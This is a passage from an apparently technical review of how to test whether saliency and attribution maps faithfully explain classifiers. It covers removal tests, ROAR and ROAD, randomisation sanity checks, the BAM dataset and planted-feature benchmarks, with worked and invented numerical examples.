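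The prediction can also change while the map stays the same. Adding a constant to one class's logit moves the threshold between the classes, which can change the prediction. It doesn't affect any of the logit gradients, so a map of a given class's logit should stay exactly the same.

Comparing a map with its model's behaviour avoids both problems. In the cow example, the developer could replace the grass with sand and see whether each classifier's confidence falls. If only the old classifier's confidence falls, the maps ought to differ, so their similarity would need explaining.

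Similar maps can be a warning sign when the models have different tasks. OSCAR (2025) correlates the rankings of image regions across models trained on different targets to locate shortcuts. Suppose one model diagnoses a disease from chest X-rays and another identifies the hospital that took them. If both rank the corner with the hospital's marker highly, the diagnostic model may be using the hospital as a clue to the disease.

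The correlation needs a reference value here as well. In an invented example with five regions, the hospital model ranks the corner first, followed by the shoulders, the heart, the right lung and the left lung. A diagnostic model trained on balanced data, in which the disease is equally common at every hospital, ranks them in the opposite order, so its Spearman correlation with the hospital model is −1. A second diagnostic model, trained on unbalanced data, ranks the corner first but otherwise keeps the balanced model's order. Its correlation with the hospital model is 0, which would look harmless without the balanced model's −1 for comparison.

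Two models can also use the same region for different reasons. The lungs may show both the disease and the image quality typical of a hospital's scanner. A high correlation therefore identifies regions to investigate but doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Covering the corner marker, or swapping it for another hospital's, would show whether the diagnosis depends on it.

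## Removing pixels to test whether a map is faithful

Covering a hospital's marker tests one region that a researcher already suspects. In a removal test, researchers cover many regions one after another, in order of their scores on the map, and record how the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, covering the highest-scoring regions should change the output most.

### Deletion and insertion curves

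The two most common removal tests come from Petsiuk and colleagues. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) describe them step by step in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. In the deletion test, the code blacks out the region with the highest score, runs the model again and records its confidence in the class it predicted for the intact image. It then blacks out the next region as well, and continues until the whole image is black. If $c_0$ is the confidence for the intact image and $c_k$ the confidence after step $k$ of $K$, the area under the deletion curve is

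$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}$$

A smaller area is better because it means that confidence fell earlier. In an invented example with four regions, confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the area is $(0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10)/4 = 0.30$. A map with the reverse ranking might produce 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10, for an area of 0.70.

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) explains that the canvas is blurred instead of black because sharp pixels on a black canvas disturb the model even more than black pixels on a photograph do. The study alters ten pixels per step because a single pixel hardly changes the information in an image.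 The gap that Rabbi and colleagues reported for quantised networks combines the two tests.

Both tests use only the ranking of the regions. To test the sizes of the scores, Gomez and colleagues correlated each region's score with the change in confidence when that region was deleted or inserted. For six kinds of map from a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs, this correlation was between 0.31 and 0.57 for deletion and slightly below zero for insertion. A region with twice the score of another therefore does not reliably change the model's confidence twice as much.

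### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The equivalent tests for text usually remove a few tokens at once. Let $p(x)$ be the model's confidence in its prediction for the text $x$, and $r_k$ the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r_k)$$

where $x \setminus r_k$ is the text without those tokens. High comprehensiveness means the model needed the top tokens. Low sufficiency means they were enough by themselves, so on this measure, despite its name, a lower value is better.

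Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to "The plot drags but the acting is superb" being a positive review. Its confidence is 0.35 without "superb" and 0.85 with only "superb". Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency 0.05, and both support a map that ranks "superb" first. If the review contained "superb and brilliant" instead, removing one of the two words might change nothing, so comprehensiveness for the top word would be close to zero even though that word would still be sufficient.

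Researchers often average comprehensiveness over several values of $k$. This average equals the starting confidence minus the average height of the deletion curve at those values, so it depends on the model's confidence, as it did for the pruned language models.

The code also has to replace a removed token with something or leave an ungrammatical sentence. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter when the map itself comes from erasing tokens. Using zeros gave high scores to punctuation and the word "to". Averaging over plausible substitute words lowered those scores, and the resulting deletion curve fell faster than the curves for zeros or a marker for unknown words.

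### The choice of fill-in

A photograph with half of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Gomez and colleagues found that masking 40% of an image was already enough to move a network's internal representation of it far from those of intact test images. Blurring also shifted the representation, but by less.

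Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, those networks reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

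Changing the fill-in for removed pixels can change which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied only the fill-in, using fixed colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept part of the original's frequencies. The ranking of the methods by deletion area depended strongly on the fill-in, as it did for a vision transformer.

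The problem already exists in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best removal order ranks the pixels by that product. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give this order. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, so the pixel's original value no longer matters. Picard and colleagues also prove that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal in this case.

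For example, take two pixels with weights 3 and 1 and values 0.1 and 0.9. Filling them with zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel should come first. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first pixel should come first. This noise is never negative and raises the output here, so putting the first pixel first is best only if the test ignores the direction of the change. Neither fill-in is wrong, since filling with zero measures the effect of a pixel going dark and adding noise measures the effect of it varying.

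Insertion rankings changed much less with the fill-in. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of insertion's area came from images far from the training data, measured by distance in the network's internal representation, while 80% of deletion's area came from images that were still fairly close. They suspect that, whatever the fill-in, insertion gives higher scores to maps that make the image recognisable again in as few steps as possible.

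None of the fill-ins they tried both removed information thoroughly and kept the images close to the training data. Even when the fill-in covered the entire image, the network usually predicted some class with confidence. They propose instead a fill-in image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer is zero. This balances the two goals better for one network, but the image depends on the network, so two models from different training settings would get different fill-ins, which adds another difference to the comparison.

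### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") because images with pixels removed are unfamiliar to the original network. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from random initial weights on the modified images. Lower accuracy in the new network indicates a better map. They repeated this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels removed, and averaged the accuracy of five networks at each level.

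Removing pixels in the order given by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation harmed accuracy less than removing them at random, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. An edge detector did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it, one that squares the gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, were far better than random.

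Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. This required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

Removing pixels can also add information about shapes if the mask depends on the image's content, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. A better map may leave a clearer shape. If a map highlights exactly the bird, removing its top pixels leaves a grey silhouette of a bird, which a retrained network can learn to recognise.

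ROAR's more basic limitation is that it tests a new network rather than the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) interprets ROAR as a test of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows the difference between these two questions. They generated data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label, and made the worst possible map by ranking the other 12 first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12 features without retraining, but when they retrained the model, its accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the informative four. They take this as evidence that retraining exposes a bad map.

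However, all 16 features in this dataset share a disturbance. The best linear model gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because it uses them to subtract the disturbance from the other four. The original model depended on these 12 features, so a faithful map should assign them importance. Retraining lets the new model cancel the disturbance in another way, which hides this dependence.

ROAR is a poor choice for comparing training settings because it tests newly trained networks, and the original classifiers affect the result only through their maps. Suppose one classifier recognises cows by the grass and another by the animal, and both have faithful maps. A network retrained on photographs without grass can still learn to recognise the cows, so the first classifier's map gets a bad score. DiffROAR, a later variant that compares retraining on the top-ranked pixels with retraining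 on the bottom-ranked ones, also relies on new networks.

### Filling in from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues introduced a fix that takes less compute, ROAD ("remove and debias"), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The removed area blends into its surroundings, so the outline of the mask reveals much less than it would if the area were filled with a uniform colour. The resulting image is also closer to the images the original network was trained on, so ROAD does not retrain the network.

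To check whether they could skip retraining, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without it, filling in the removed pixels the same way each time. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and at 0.94 when the least important were removed first. This supports using ROAD, which skips retraining, to compare attribution methods on one network, but it doesn't show that ROAD scores from two different networks are comparable.

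*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD's fill-in relies on properties of images, so ROAD does not work for other kinds of data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurrier maps. A training setting that only makes gradients smoother could therefore raise the ROAD score without making the maps more faithful. A simple check would be to blur both models' maps by the same amount before the test.

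### Models that respond differently to removal

Even with a perfect fill-in, two networks can respond differently to the same missing pixels. One may start out more confident or be less sensitive to gaps. These differences change the area under the curve regardless of what the map shows.

In the benchmark by Gomez and colleagues, ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples, had the worst deletion area of all the models, at 0.30. The six ResNet-50 maps had areas between 0.02 and 0.04. In the insertion test, ProtoPNet scored 0.37, better than all six, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.27. A network that handles missing pixels well would lose confidence slowly in the deletion test and gain it quickly in the insertion test, even with an uninformative map.

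Correcting for such differences is harder than it seems. In the following invented comparison, each model has a mean confidence on intact images, an insertion area for its maps, and an insertion area for a random order of pixels.

| Quantity | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on intact images | 0.90 | 0.60 | |
| Insertion area, random order | 0.45 | 0.33 | |
| Insertion area, map's order | 0.63 | 0.48 | Model 1 |
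| Area divided by confidence | 0.70 | 0.80 | Model 2 |
| Gain over random order | 0.18 | 0.15 | Model 1 |
| Gain divided by (confidence − random area) | 0.40 | 0.56 | Model 2 |

Model 1 has the better raw area, largely because it is more confident. Dividing by confidence removes that advantage but does not account for how quickly each model recovers when pixels return in any order. Subtracting the random area accounts for this recovery, but a more confident model can still gain more. The last row divides the gain by the largest possible gain, assuming that a partly restored image cannot make the model more confident than the intact one, which is usually but not always true. A researcher who chooses the normalisation after seeing the results can therefore choose which model scores better.

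*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) studies whether pruning makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a transformer trained on ImageNet, then restored some of its accuracy through either ordinary training on labels or distillation, which trains the pruned network to reproduce the original's output probabilities. A control network received the same training on labels without pruning. Zhang scored attribution maps for 2,000 images with deletion and insertion, and repeated both tests with random maps. The table shows four of the networks, and the two gains are differences between the averages.

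| Network | Confidence | Insertion | Insertion ÷ confidence | Insertion gain over random | Deletion | Deletion gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.770 | 0.205 | 0.216 | 0.178 |
| Trained further, not pruned | 0.889 | 0.708 | 0.790 | 0.324 | 0.210 | 0.175 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.748 | 0.557 | 0.738 | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.117 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 0.524 | 0.321 | 0.599 | 0.239 | 0.076 | 0.006 |

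For both distilled networks, insertion divided by confidence is lower than for the original, which suggests that pruning made the maps worse, but the gain over random is higher, which suggests the opposite. The gain rose because insertion area fell more for the random order than for the real maps. The random order's area was 0.394 for the original network, 0.301 at 70% pruning and 0.082 at 90%.

Dividing the gain by the room above the random area, as in the invented example, gives 0.54 for the original, 0.57 at 70% pruning and 0.54 at 90%. By this measure, pruning made hardly any difference, so neither of the opposing conclusions has much support. These ratios use averages over all the images, and ratios computed image by image could differ somewhat.

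Deletion is also misleading when removing pixels in any order quickly destroys the prediction, because the test then can't distinguish a good map from a bad one. At 90% pruning, the raw area fell from 0.216 to 0.076, which would normally count as a large improvement, but the area for random maps fell to 0.082, so the real maps were barely better than chance. Zhang concludes that the pruned networks are fragile and lose confidence when almost any pixels disappear. In a separate test, replacing a random 10% of the internal activations with their averages left the 90% pruned network with 1% of its accuracy, compared with 76% for the original.

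The control without pruning is just as important, because without it we could mistake the effects of further training for effects of pruning. Further training alone raised the insertion area from 0.599 to 0.708, partly by making the network more confident. For most of the neuron, feature and attribution measures in the study, it had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%. Zhang's uncertainty intervals cover variation across images and classes but not across training runs, so new runs might shift these values too.

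### Training on mixed images

Tolerance to missing regions is a particular problem in studies of augmentation because some augmentations directly train networks to have it. Mixed-sample augmentation combines two training images into one. Mixup overlays them, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other. Both mix the labels too, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat has the target probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A network trained with CutMix has often seen objects with a piece missing.

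In another invented example, an ordinary network has a deletion area of 0.20 for its maps and 0.40 for a random order, while a CutMix network has 0.35 and 0.60. CutMix made the maps worse if we compare raw areas, but better if we compare gains over random, which are 0.20 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the CutMix network.

Won, Bae and Kim (2023), in *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, introduced a metric designed to minimise the influence of a network's robustness to occlusion, so that the scores of differently trained networks would reflect their maps. They report that several mixed-sample augmentations lowered interpretability and that mixing the labels contributed significantly. The role of the labels is plausible, because training towards mixed labels such as 0.7 and 0.3 also changes how confident a network becomes. Confidence therefore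 needs a separate check, since correcting for robustness to occlusion does not necessarily correct for confidence.

An earlier version of the study, *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023), measured faithfulness, agreement with humans, and the number of concepts people can recognise in the network. Agreement with humans measures plausibility, so a drop in it would not show that the maps had become less faithful.

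### A test designed for comparing models

Hesse and colleagues tried to solve both problems at once, the unfamiliar images and the lack of comparability between models. They divide each image into 16 patches and delete one at a time, restoring it before deleting the next. For each patch they record how much the logit of the correct class drops, and they add up the map's scores inside the patch. The result for an image is the Spearman correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums. Averaged over $N$ images, the score is

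$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho\Big(\big[A(x_n; f)\text{ summed over patch } m\big]_{m},\ \big[f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big]_{m}\Big)$$

where $x_n^{(m)}$ is image $n$ without patch $m$. A rank correlation does not depend on the size of the drops, so a model can't improve its score just by having larger logits.

Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune each network for 30 epochs, with one random patch deleted from half of the training images, so that the network is familiar with altered images. The patch's position doesn't depend on the image's content, so the network can't use it to infer the class. The same fine-tuned network can then be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each method. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took them about seven hours.

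Fine-tuning slightly changes the network being tested. Accuracy on intact images hardly changed for most architectures, and rose from 76.1% to 76.9% for ResNet-50. The fine-tuned ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. This comparison is lenient because two architectures may differ more than two training settings do.

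Fine-tuning made the network more tolerant of deleted patches. Its accuracy with the most damaging patch deleted rose from 42% to 54%. In a study of CutMix or a similar augmentation, fine-tuning would give the network trained without the augmentation some of the same training, which could shrink the difference being studied.

### What the 23 methods and the design changes showed

Hesse and colleagues used this score to evaluate 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. Among the methods that work with any architecture, Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline scored highest on a ResNet-50, at 0.25. By chance alone, the correlation across 16 patches in a single image would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.26. An average of 0.25 over 50,000 images is clearly better than chance, but the agreement is weak. Grad-CAM did well, and SmoothGrad lowered the scores of the methods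 it was combined with.

Taking absolute values also lowered the scores of the better methods, although earlier deletion tests had favoured absolute values. Hesse and colleagues traced part of this conflict to ordinary deletion tests, which compute the map once, for the intact image, and keep using it after most of the image has been removed. When they recomputed the map after each step, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best in the deletion test too.

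The ranking of methods was stable under changes to the test. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from a random-noise fill-in and 0.96 with the ranking from a blurred one, after fine-tuning on the same fill-in. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of at least 0.90. With 64 patches, however, most methods differed little, scoring between 0 and 0.06.

Networks designed to be interpretable scored much higher, with BagNet-33 reaching 0.80. BagNet-33 classifies small pieces of the image separately and averages the evidence, so deleting one patch removes roughly that patch's contribution and little else. This makes a test that deletes single patches almost perfectly suited to such a network.

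Deleting each patch on its own works less well for networks that combine evidence. If a network recognises a dog by either its head or its body, deleting only one of them changes little. A map that ranks both highest therefore scores badly, even though it describes the network reasonably well. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for combinations of patches, but consider this acceptable because any explanation has to simplify the model.

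They then compared architectures and design choices:

| Change | Effect on the scores of most attribution methods |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 | Higher |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) instead of ResNet-50 | Lower |
| More layers (ResNets with 18 to 152) | Lower |
| Wider layers | Lower |
| No batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training | Higher |
| No bias terms either | Higher still |
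| Maps of the probability instead of the logit | Lower |

More accurate networks tended to have lower best scores. Hesse and colleagues see this as evidence for the often-mentioned trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but redundancy could also produce this pattern. If larger and more accurate networks recognise an object from more of its parts, deleting a single patch will change their logits less, and small, irregular differences will decide how the patches are ranked. Deleting pairs of patches as well would help to determine whether the lower scores come from redundancy or from less faithful maps.

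The result for probabilities may also have a simpler explanation. The test defines a patch's importance as the drop in the logit, even when the map explains the probability. Adding the same function to every logit would also change the score without changing any prediction. A fairer comparison would measure the drop in probability for probability maps.

Retraining the ResNet-50 with other seeds left the ranking of methods almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.996. These seeds varied only the fine-tuning, which always began from the same published weights. Two ResNets trained separately from scratch could differ more. The study does not measure that difference, which is needed as a baseline when using the score to compare training settings.

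## Tests in which the right answer is known

In a removal test, researchers use altered images to infer which pixels a model used. They can avoid some of the uncertainty in that inference by building a case in which they already know part of the answer. In a randomisation test, they destroy what the model has learned and check whether its maps change. In a planted-feature test, they add a signal to the data and design the task so that the model must use that signal to do it well.

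### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests. The weight test replaces the weights of a trained network's top layer (the one nearest the output) with random values and computes the maps again. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues to the bottom. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. If a method's maps stay the same throughout, they can't help debug the model, because they would look the same if the model had learned nothing.

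"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and ran the same test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing. It compared the maps using Spearman correlation, with and without the signs of their values, and for ImageNet also SSIM and HOG correlation. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, did not respond to the randomisation on any network. Integrated Gradients maps lost their signs but kept the outline of the object.

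An Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. For one X-ray, its Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights, and a doctor could take either for a sensible explanation. The comparison covers a single X-ray, judged by eye, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The label test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorise them, and its test accuracy stays at chance. Adebayo and colleagues compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, on the digit and clothing datasets. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores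 to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained clearly visible.

The label test compares two training settings, so it needs a seed baseline. Adebayo and colleagues compared their statistics only with random noise, so they couldn't tell whether shuffling the labels changes the maps more than a new seed would.

A failed label test can also mislead. The background of a handwritten digit is uniformly black, so a network that memorises the images has to use the strokes, just like a network that recognises digits. Faithful maps of the two networks could therefore highlight many of the same pixels.

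### Why passing shows only dependence on the model

A map can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly. Suppose a method returns random noise seeded with the network's weights. Changing any weight changes the whole map, so the method passes the weight test, but its maps contain no information about which pixels matter.

Reversing the pixel rankings in both the original and the randomised map wouldn't change the result either, because their Spearman correlation would stay the same. A method that ranks pixels in exactly the reverse of the correct order therefore gets the same result as one that ranks them correctly. Passing the test only rules out that the maps ignore the model.

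Adebayo and colleagues intended their tests as checks to run before using a method. Others have ranked methods by how similar their maps are before and after randomisation, counting lower similarity as better. Binder and colleagues object to this use. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the weight randomisation test. But it did clearly better than all three when Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also did better in this removal test.

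Noisy maps have a low SSIM whatever happens to the model, which explains part of the conflict. The rest comes from how randomisation changes the network.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues write a partly randomised network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the trained lower layers and $g$ the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever the weights in $g$, so a faithful map gives that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of a VGG-16, the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still gave little importance to a lake, grass and skin, and picked out a fish's outline and a person's facial features. Because a faithful method's maps should keep some similarity after randomisation, a test that rewards dissimilar maps can give a less faithful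 method a better score.

Skip connections preserve even more. Networks such as ResNets copy a layer's input past that layer and add it to the layer's output. Near a given image, such a network behaves roughly like

$$f(x; \theta) \approx A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the randomised weights and $B$ for the part that travels through the copy. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left its 1,000 class logits clearly correlated with their earlier values. The maps should stay similar in this case because the outputs do.

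A third argument applies to networks without skip connections as well. Suppose a neuron in the lowest random layer receives a group of strong activations and an equally large group of weak ones, and every strong activation is at least $K$ times every weak one. The weights are random, normally distributed and centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

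$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan K$$

This is 15% for $K = 2$ and 3% for $K = 10$. Image regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore tend to dominate the maps even after randomisation. The theorem covers only one neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments for whole networks.

These arguments matter most for the early steps of the test, when many trained layers remain. They don't explain away the bone X-ray result, where all the weights were random. A trained network and a random one compute very different functions, and nearly identical maps can't describe both.

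Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. They also suggest measuring changes only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out the contribution of skip connections. Both refinements depend on the architecture, so the test would lose its generality. Randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations first.

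*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2024) proposes two fixes. Smooth MPRT averages each map over several slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing maps, which reduces the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises all the weights and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity statistic. An edge detector's map would not become more complex, nor would a map that was already pure noise, so both would fail, as they should. The fixes make the test fairer to methods with little noise, but passing it still shows only that the maps depend on the model.

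The outcome also varies with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four gradient-based methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They judged the maps of 15 detections by eye. Random weights changed Guided Backpropagation's maps strongly in EfficientDet-D0 but only weakly in Faster R-CNN. Guided Backpropagation gives special treatment to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method behaves much like a plain gradient there. In Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM between the maps.

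The result of the weight test also depends on the task. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld redesigned the test using images that combine several objects or parts of objects, which controls where the relevant features are. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. A researcher who compares two kinds of network should therefore run the test on both, with the images used in the comparison. The test is still used alongside others. In *qZACH-ViT*, for example, Angelakis (2026) combined 168 weight-randomisation checks with removal and stability tests for small medical-image classifiers.

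### BAM: two classifiers trained on the same images

With randomisation, we know that a map should change, but not what it should look like afterwards. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced a dataset, BAM, that gives more guidance. It consists of 100,000 images, each with an object such as a dog or a backpack pasted at a random position into a scene such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. It has ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of every combination. Yang and Kim trained two classifiers on the same images with different labels, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

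| Classifier | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy with the object removed | Accuracy with the scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to name objects | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained to name scenes | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

The balanced design guarantees that the object classifier uses the object. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene gives no clue to the object, and a classifier that ignored the object would be right only 10% of the time. The scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly in the removal check, which suggests that it doesn't need the object, though the object may still have some effect on its output. BAM therefore establishes relative importance, meaning that the object matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier.

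The model contrast score tests whether maps reflect this difference. Yang and Kim scale each map from 0 to 1 and average the values inside the object's region over correctly classified images. They then subtract the scene classifier's average from the object classifier's. An edge detector scores 0 if both averages cover the same images. Because of the scaling, a single extreme pixel can distort the score.

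A researcher comparing training settings could use this as a trial run, because the two classifiers were trained in settings with a known difference in what the models need. If a method and a statistic can't detect this difference, they are unlikely to detect a subtler effect of augmentation or pruning.

Yang and Kim also varied how important an object was to the classifier. They pasted a dog into every training image of one to ten scene classes, always including bamboo forests. The dog should matter less as it appears in more classes, because it becomes less useful for identifying the scene. With the dog in one class, removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. The drop was still 14 percentage points with the dog in six classes, but almost disappeared with seven or more. The number of classes is therefore only a rough measure of the dog's importance, and a good method's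 scores need not fall steadily as that number increases.

Two further scores use a single model. One, the input dependence rate, is the share of images in which the scene classifier's map gives the pasted object a lower average score than the scene pixels the object covers. Even a faithful method might not reach 100%, because the object sometimes covers a blank wall that mattered even less to the classifier.

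For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim add a dog-like pattern optimised to leave all the logits nearly unchanged, then check whether the attribution scores in that region also stay nearly the same. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores the pattern. If the pattern hides evidence that contributed 2 points to a logit and adds 2 points of new evidence, the logit stays the same even though the model now relies on the pattern.

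Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant objects. Their ranking of the methods depended on which of the three metrics they used.

### Relabelled data and logical rules

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. The classifier in the bamboo forest example recognised 78% of the forests without the dog, so it could often have ignored the dog. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing datasets so that the correct attribution was known. They then evaluated saliency maps, attention weights and rationales, which are parts of an input that a model selects as the basis for its prediction. They found several deficiencies and recommended testing new methods against known answers before relying on them.

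To force a model to use a planted feature, a researcher has to make the original content insufficient for predicting the label. Suppose a researcher relabels photographs by tossing a coin and adds a small mark to every photograph with the label 1. The original content no longer predicts the label, so a model that ignores the mark will average no more than 50% accuracy on new photographs. If a model reaches 95%, removing the mark must change its prediction on at least 45% of the photographs.

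The same argument works when the new labels still partly match the content. If the content alone allows at most 70% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, at least 20% of the predictions must depend on the mark. Accuracy has to be measured on new photographs, since a model can memorise the training labels. The bound doesn't identify which predictions depend on the mark, so it suits averages over a dataset better than judgements of single maps. Each label should have its own mark, since a map can't highlight the absence of a mark.

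Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, constrained the model more tightly with data generated by logical rules. Each input is a short row of values, such as −1 and 1. The label follows from AND, OR or XOR gates, where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Some values have no effect on the label. Schwenke and Atzmueller generated every possible row for each of 21 datasets, and based their main results on the networks that reached 100% accuracy, about three quarters of them. A network that labels every row correctly must change its prediction whenever changing a value would change the label.

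A method fails on a row if it scores a needed value below the highest-scored irrelevant value. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the way of handling negative scores that gave the fewest failures. The table shows the failure rates of some of the 14 methods, with both classes weighted equally.

| Method | Rows on which the method failed |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
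| Kernel SHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| Attention weights | 48% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% |

These rates should be compared with chance. If a row has two needed values and two irrelevant ones, random scores rank both needed values highest one time in six, so they fail 83% of the time. The methods probably did better than random scores, but none was fully reliable for any type of rule, and all did poorly on XOR.

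A method can fail the test even if it described the network correctly. A network with perfect accuracy always predicts the right class, but its logit can still vary, and Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that irrelevant values probably shift it slightly. Take an AND gate with two false inputs. Changing either one alone leaves the label false, and may leave the logit the same too. If so, occlusion gives both inputs a score of 0, and an irrelevant value that shifts the logit by 0.01 outranks them. Each score is correct about the effect of changing one value, but one score per value can't show that the two inputs only matter together, which is why Schwenke and Atzmueller argue for scores that cover pairs or larger groups.

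Schwenke and Atzmueller's data also support an objection to ROAR. They masked every value that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant value, then retrained the networks. The retrained networks were more accurate than the unmasked values should have allowed, even when combined with statistical guesses about the masked ones. The average excess ranged from 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method. They conclude that the masks themselves carried information about the class.

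### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

Plain gradients pass both randomisation tests. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) asked whether that makes them correct. They tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their study therefore tests how a change in training affects the correctness of the maps, whereas the higher Gini index of maps from adversarially trained networks shows only that those maps are more concentrated.

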